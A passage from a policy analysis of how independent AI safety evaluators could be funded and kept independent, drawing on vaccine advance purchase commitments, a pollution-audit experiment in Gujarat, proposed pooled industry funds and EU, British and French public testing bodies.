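The entry model shows what a guarantee might cost. With a 60% chance of demand in one year, the illustrative firm was €0.52 million short of breaking even. A government could give it that sum immediately. Or it could promise a yearly payment, G, for five years, only if demand fails to appear. Since that has a probability of 40%, the promise closes the gap when

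0.4 × G × 3.79 ÷ 1.1 = €0.52 million

which gives a G of about €0.38 million. On average, the guarantee costs the same as the grant. But the government pays nothing if demand appears, and about €1.9 million over five years if it doesn't.

The government should get evaluations in return for the money, such as second opinions on important results or tests of models already on the market. If the firm keeps 20% of its revenue after running costs, it would need €1.9 million of orders a year to earn €0.38 million. That is more than half of what the AI Office's tender pays per year, so the Office could afford such guarantees for only one or two firms at that budget.

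A guarantee can also leave an evaluator with little reason to look for other clients, if the evaluator earns the same with or without them. The government could avoid this by covering only part of the shortfall and reducing the guarantee each year.

### Work for other clients

An evaluator loses less when demand is late if it can sell its skills elsewhere, as notified bodies already do. At the end of 2025, Team-NB's members had 17,260 certificates in force under the EU's medical device regulations and 21,142 under ISO 13485, an international quality standard for device manufacturers. The same auditors can often work on both.

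Cyber evaluators can find other work fairly easily, because banks and power companies also pay people to attack their systems. Software for testing AI agents is useful to any company that deploys them. Tests for bioweapons risk have few other buyers, although the biologists who run them could advise DNA manufacturers or public health agencies. A government with a limited budget could therefore give evaluators of biological risk longer guarantees and expect cyber evaluators to find more of their own work.

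A government could also employ some evaluators itself. Soder and Oueslati suggest that the EU and its member states look to France's National Institute for the Security of AI as a model. Public employees can do research between model releases and don't depend on a steady flow of customers. But if a government gives most of the work to its own staff, less will be left for the private evaluators it has funded.

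### A promise to buy vaccines

An advance purchase commitment goes further than a guarantee to one firm. It is a binding public promise to buy a stated quantity at a stated price from suppliers that may not exist yet. The best-known example covers vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to bring these vaccines to poor countries. Legal agreements followed in 2009, and GSK and Pfizer signed the first supply contracts in March 2010.

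The target was 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer that promised to supply a share of this for ten years could earn the same share of the $1.5 billion. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, or 15%, so each could earn $225 million.

The fund paid this money as a supplement of $3.50 per dose. The vaccine alliance Gavi and the receiving countries together paid the base price, which was at most $3.50. A manufacturer therefore got up to $7 for each of its first 64 million doses ($225 million ÷ $3.50) and had to supply the remaining 236 million at $3.50 or less. The high early price helped pay for factories, and the lower price afterwards kept the vaccine affordable. If no manufacturer had produced a suitable vaccine, the donors would have kept their money.

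Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Three vaccines had become available, over 150 million children had received one, and the programme had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, joined only in 2020, so the programme depended on two large companies for ten years.

Critics and defenders disagree about how much of this the commitment caused. GSK and Pfizer had been developing their vaccines for rich countries since before the pledge, so critics argue that the donors paid for something that already existed. Defenders reply that poor countries usually wait many years for a vaccine after it exists, because nobody builds enough factories for them. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi also bought in those years but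 without such a commitment. They found that coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate about five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine.

That comparison partly supports the defenders. The two vaccines had different manufacturers and supply problems, and Gavi's ordinary purchases might have attracted enough supply without the supplement. The commitment probably sped up delivery of vaccines that were nearly ready, but there is little evidence that it caused anyone to invent one.

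### A promise to buy evaluations

The AI Office could promise to buy 20 evaluations a year for three years at €150,000 each, from any evaluator that reaches a published score for competence and independence. This would cost at most €9 million, about as much as its first tender. An evaluator that committed to five a year would receive €2.25 million over the three years. If no other evaluator qualified, the AI Office would spend only that amount.

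The AI Office could limit its promise to the shortfall, so that it doesn't pay for evaluations that providers would have bought anyway. If providers ordered 12 of the 20 evaluations in a year, the AI Office would buy the other eight. Evaluators would have the same amount of work, and better enforcement of the Code would save the AI Office money because providers would order more evaluations themselves.

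Evaluations are harder to buy this way than vaccines. Every dose of a vaccine is meant to be the same, and the World Health Organization checks its quality. Two evaluations of the same model can differ widely, so a fixed price rewards the evaluator that does the least work. The AI Office would have to set a minimum number of working days and have another team repeat some of the tests.

Evaluators also need access to the models, so the AI Office should back its promise with its power to appoint experts and demand access when a provider refuses.

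The promise has to be credible for several years, which is difficult for the Commission because the EU's current seven-year budget ends in 2027. The Commission would have to set the money aside before then or wait for the next budget. A political declaration that the EU intends to buy evaluations would give an evaluator little reason to hire staff.

If the vaccine experience is a guide, a commitment of this kind would work best for evaluations that competent teams can already do, such as tests of biological knowledge or cyberattack skills. It would pay for more staff, so the teams could evaluate several models at once. It is less suitable for evaluations of loss-of-control risk, where METR didn't consider its own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Nobody can yet write a good specification for those evaluations, so research grants should come first.

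## Who should pay if assessors are to stay independent?

Providers can easily afford to pay for assessments, but an assessor has a reason to be lenient if the company it assesses chooses and pays it. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less, after a central fund took over paying the auditors and a lottery assigned them to factories. A central fund could work for AI too, but a useful lottery needs more assessors than currently exist.

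### Four possible payers

| Payer | Independence | Stability | Scale | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Weak if it also picks the assessor | Good while laws or customers require assessments | Very large | The provider |
| State | Free of the provider, but exposed to political aims | Depends on budgets and elections | Small so far in the EU | Taxpayers |
| Philanthropy | Good, unless donors own shares in AI companies | Depends on a few donors | Tens of millions of dollars | Donors |
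| Pooled industry fund | Good if the industry doesn't control it | Good if contributions are compulsory | Potentially large | All providers together |

Providers have by far the most money. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, more than 50 times what the AI Office's tender pays.

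But a provider that picks its assessor can also drop it. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the older case of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions from consulting for the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

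Donations mostly avoid this conflict, but in July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie considered them too unpredictable and too small to support a large field of assessors. METR's $71 million suggests that donations have grown since then, but METR is only one organisation, and its donors may lose interest.

Insurers could become a fifth payer. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims, so it has a good reason to hire a strict assessor. However, a catastrophe that has never happened is hard to price, and a large enough one would bankrupt the insurer.

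### Should taxpayers pay for rich companies?

Subsidies for assessors can shift the cost of complying with the law from wealthy providers to taxpayers. The middle estimate of demand was 42 engagements a year, which at €200,000 each would cost €8.4 million, or €1.2 million for each of seven providers. Koivula and Tlaie put the capital spending of top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion. No provider of that size needs help with a bill that is less than 0.01% of even the lower figure.

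This objection is convincing for evaluations that providers have already promised to commission under the Code. It is much weaker for work that no provider would buy, such as a second opinion on its own model or a test method that every assessor can use. Providers also shouldn't pay for some kinds of work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that only non-industry money should fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies should pay for shared testing tools.

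Start-up costs are harder to fund, because a new assessor has no fees yet. A government could lend the money and recover it from later fees. For example, an assessor with a €600,000 advance and €1 million in yearly fees could repay the advance in six years using 10% of its fees. Providers would eventually bear most of the cost, and taxpayers would lose money only on assessors that failed.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

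In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its wastewater and smoke. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports.

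Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that the system still worked badly. A proper audit cost roughly 20,000 to 40,000 rupees ($430 to $850), but auditors and factories said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing business because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit.

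Together with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group of 240 kept the old system. The other 233 got a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- A lottery decided which auditor each factory got.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough for proper measurements and a small profit.
- Independent experts repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits, typically within about a week.
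- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate third got 35,000.

The repeat measurements showed how much the auditors were cheating. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of the readings reported under the old system were just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but only 19% of the repeat measurements were. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%. The gap fell from 54 percentage points to 25, so the new system removed more than half of this misreporting.

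Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers had experts measure pollution in both groups. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in waste water, averaged about 150 milligrams per litre under the new system and about 300 under the old one. Particles in smoke averaged just under 200 parts per million under the new system and more than 250 under the old one, both above the legal limit of 150.

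Duflo and colleagues also tested more frequent government inspections. In a larger sample of factories, a randomly chosen half received 3.1 inspections a year instead of 1.4. The regulator cited these factories for violations more than twice as often but seldom imposed costly penalties, and in the preliminary results pollution didn't fall significantly. The AI Office might get a similar result if it sends many requests for information but never fines anyone.

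The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The auditors had volunteered, probably because of the better pay. Around 30% of factories in both groups submitted no audit report at all, mostly without punishment. The new system cost about $580 more per factory per year, and the researchers valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per factory. They considered both figures too uncertain to rule out the possibility that the system had no net benefit to society.

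### What AI could copy from Gujarat

Many proposals for AI assessors resemble Gujarat's old rules for auditors, which required qualifications and rotation and threatened auditors with the loss of their licence. Those rules didn't prevent widespread false reporting while factories chose and paid their own auditors. The evidence covers only one Indian state and one kind of audit, but it is a good reason not to rely on accreditation alone.

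The central pool and the fixed fee would be fairly easy to copy. AI evaluations vary more than factory visits do, so a fund should probably fix a price per working day. At €2,500 per person per day, four people working for 20 days would cost the €200,000 assumed above. The fund would also have to decide how many days a model needs, because assessors paid by the day have an incentive to take too long.

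Repeat checks would also work to some extent. If the fund rechecked a random 20% of 42 engagements, it would need about eight checks a year. An assessor with five engagements would have a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked. Repeating every test would cost €1.6 million, so it would make sense to repeat only the most important ones.

A second expert can measure the true level of pollution, but two competent teams can reach different results on the same AI model, as the range of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. A repeat check could show whether an AI assessor did the work and reported it honestly, but often not whether its judgement was right. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would just encourage all assessors to use the same methods.

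Planted faults are a better basis for a bonus. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to slip an extra $20 into a cash register and see whether the cashier reports it. They considered this impractical for pollution, because the regulator would have to encourage factories to pollute. A blind test with faults planted in AI models doesn't have that drawback.

The lottery is the hardest part to copy. If only three assessors are qualified to test for biological risk, and one has a conflict of interest and another is busy, the fund has to send the third. Even with all three available, a provider with two new models a year would meet the same assessor every 18 months on average, so the assessor would still want to stay on good terms with the provider.

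Anthropic (2026) suggested in a June policy framework that governments rate evaluators and randomly assign the highly rated ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. This would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient evaluator, but excluding those with lower ratings would shrink an already tiny pool. Until there are more assessors, the fund could choose one and explain its choice. The provider could object on grounds of security or a conflict of interest, but not because it prefers another assessor.

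### A common fund for assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, to which frontier companies would contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A share of 0.05%, for example, would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Donors could also contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would bring together the first members and provide the initial funding.

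The fund would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, with input from companies and civil society. This arrangement could ease concerns about competitors pooling their resources. Assessors would need good internal security and a record of testing models, and would use approved methods that could change as the technology develops. They would have to stop assessing a company after a set period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

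The AI Safety Fund is a small precedent for rival companies pooling money for safety. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and several philanthropic organisations pledged an initial $10 million to it for academic research on evaluating models, according to Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund*. But a company risks much less by funding academic research than by funding a test that might delay its next release.

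Capital spending is an awkward basis for the contributions. A developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending of its own, while a company like Google builds data centres that also serve its other businesses. Companies would argue about which spending counts. A fee per model would be simpler. If seven providers each released two models a year that needed evaluation, 14 fees of €600,000 would cover the €8.4 million.

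The proposed contributions are also far larger than the cost of the evaluations that the Code requires. One company's contribution at the bottom of the range would cover roughly the middle estimate of that cost, and seven would cover it several times over. If the fund tried to spend all this money quickly, it would mostly bid up the salaries of the same few experts. It would be better to start with a smaller levy or to spend the surplus on training and research.

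A voluntary fund would be fragile because a company that disliked its assessor could leave and save at least $10 million, and the others might follow. The EU could make contributions compulsory, as it does under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay the Commission a yearly supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Such a fee needs careful drafting. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

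Pooling also doesn't remove interests that all the companies share. No single company could reward a lenient assessor, but together they might prefer a fund that chose lenient ones. Contributors should therefore be able to question the fund's costs but not vote on who gets the work.

### Oversight of the assessors

Brundage and colleagues don't endorse any payment model, because there is little evidence about the alternatives. They call for urgent research on them, with progress by the end of 2026. In the meantime, they recommend conflict-of-interest rules under which payment doesn't depend on the result, lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and other team members disclose any they hold. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, though a recent employee could still do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor.

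They also recommend tiered accreditation. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add an endorsement in a field such as biosecurity. An organisation would qualify through its certified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited work, which would let newcomers gain experience.

A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set the standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation for bad work. Brundage and colleagues want it to have diverse funding sources, and several governments to appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government can control it. Many board members should come from outside both AI and auditing. Their remaining recommendations include:

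- independent reports on how many audits take place and how good they are
- clear rules on whether insurance covers AI risks
- audit requirements in public procurement
- research and trials to make deeper audits possible

Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. It employs about 800 people, according to Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI, so a body the size of the PCAOB would employ more people than the field it supervised. A small office that rechecked a few evaluations each year and managed the accreditation would be enough for now.

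Diverse funding is good for assessors too, but the largest funder's share matters more than the number of funders. An assessor with ten funders is still dependent if one of them provides 80% of its money.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. In the quoted reply, Altman did not specify who would pay or what the evaluators could publish.

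Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

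Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden information. These terms are clearly better than those in METR's agreement with OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, although its standing terms don't let developers remove unfavourable findings. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. SecureBio could feel that a favourable review would help it get them, even if Anthropic doesn't intend this.

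Who should pay assessors also remains unsettled. METR takes no money from AI companies, while Anthropic pays for Accenture's team. If all of Anthropic's $200 million a year went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of the firm's roughly $70 billion revenue, though the specialist unit doing the work might depend on it heavily. A test of financial independence based only on share of revenue would favour large consultancies, because a small non-profit could fail it over a single €500,000 contract.

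The companies also haven't given up the choice of evaluator. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares their policy proposals and finds OpenAI's the weakest on this point, because developers would hire their own auditors. Anthropic's framework and a draft bill in the US Congress favour evaluators that meet government standards or hold a licence. Fathom campaigns for licensing, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its criticism seems fair. Licensing alone wouldn't solve the problem, though, since a provider could still look for the most lenient licensed evaluator.

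### Working for the regulator and the regulated

METR and SecureBio both work for the AI Office and with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each role is useful, but combining them can cause problems.

Suppose an assessor helps the AI Office decide which score on a biology test should cause alarm. A provider then hires the same assessor to test its model, which scores just below that level. If the AI Office asks the assessor to review the provider's safety report, the assessor has to judge its own work, and it will be reluctant to admit that the test or the threshold was wrong.

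Confidential information is another difficulty. The assessor may know the AI Office's secret test questions, which a provider would want to see, and a provider's secrets, which the AI Office might want. Providers could respond by telling the assessor less. They might also hire it mainly because they hope the AI Office will trust a familiar name, which would be unfair to other assessors.

Banning assessors from working for both the AI Office and providers would be simple but damaging. If SecureBio had to choose between its small share of an AI Office contract and its work with providers, it might well choose the providers, and the AI Office would lose access to SecureBio's biologists.

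A narrower rule would bar an assessor from reviewing a model for the AI Office only if it had tested that model for the provider. This would do less harm and require only two capable assessors for each risk. The assessor should also publish a list of its clients and let only staff who don't work for providers see the AI Office's secret tests.

An assessor could meet the AI Office's proposed criteria for independence from providers and still get all its income from the AI Office.

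### Governments as unreliable funders

The Commission regulates AI companies, but it also wants Europe to have successful ones and supports them through its Grand Challenges. An assessor that depended on Commission contracts might worry about getting another if it found a serious fault in a European flagship model just before launch, even if nobody had told it to keep quiet. It could also feel pressure to be especially tough on American models.

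Governments also change what they want from testing. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the added job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. An assessor that relied on either government to fund its work on bias would have had to find another client.

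A contract can reduce this risk by running for several years, letting the assessor publish by default, and allowing the government to end it only for stated reasons, such as poor work. Officials who promote European AI companies should not also choose the assessors.

No contract protects an assessor for long if the budget disappears. Suppose an assessor has 20 employees, costs €3 million a year to run and gets 70% of its income from one public contract. If that contract ends, the assessor loses €175,000 a month. Reserves of €1.5 million, half a year's costs, would last less than nine months. That might be just long enough to win another Commission contract if the tender went as quickly as the one for biological risk, but not if it took as long as the one for cyber risk.

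A compulsory levy would be steadier than a yearly budget, but it would still depend on politics. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, yet the US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished it. The Senate dropped the provision.

### Should governments do the testing themselves?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that testing by a government body could be faster and more independent than building up private assessors from scratch, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. It also points to a weakness in the American proposal it discusses. Developers would have to submit models for government evaluation before release but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would offer little protection. The Code's exemption for cases where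 no evaluator is available has a similar weakness.

Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical employees and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, which makes it more than twice the size of METR. It has no legal power to demand access and depends on agreements with the companies. It still tested Anthropic's Mythos model while the Commission was waiting for an answer, so expertise and trusted relationships can achieve a lot without legal powers. But an institute that needs a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company.

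France chose a cheaper arrangement. In January 2025 it announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, without creating a new legal entity. INESIA brings together four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and a government team of data scientists who support digital regulators. Its capacity depends on the people and money these bodies assign to it. Using existing bodies avoids duplicating laboratories, but a member with urgent work of its own may have no staff to spare when a new model comes out. INESIA also can't compel a provider to give it access to a general-purpose model, since those powers belong to the AI Office.

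Both institutes face some of the conflicts of interest that affect private assessors. LNE sells testing to companies and works for the AI Office on cyber risk. The ministry directorate that supports French businesses helps steer INESIA, and the British institute is part of the department that promotes the country's technology industry. Public employees don't depend on fees, but their ministers may want favourable findings about a national company.

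An EU team wouldn't need to be as large as the British one, which also does a lot of research. In the middle estimate of demand, running the tests takes 15 full-time people. A team of 45 would leave room for developing methods and for quiet periods. At €150,000 per person, it would cost €6.75 million a year, while buying all 42 evaluations would cost €8.4 million. The difference is too small to decide whether to hire or buy, especially as the EU would struggle to recruit good people at that cost per person.

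Free public testing could take work from private assessors. If a public institute did 12 of the 42 evaluations for free, they would lose €2.4 million a year, enough to employ 16 people, though the institute might then hire some of those people.

The British experience is only mildly reassuring. METR and Apollo have grown alongside the AI Security Institute, but METR doesn't charge AI companies, so its growth is weak evidence that a business that needs fees could survive next to a free public service.

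A public institute would do the least damage if it concentrated on what private assessors can't do well, such as tests that require secret information about weapons. For ordinary evaluations, it could charge the common fund the same daily rate as private assessors, so that a provider wouldn't save money by choosing it.
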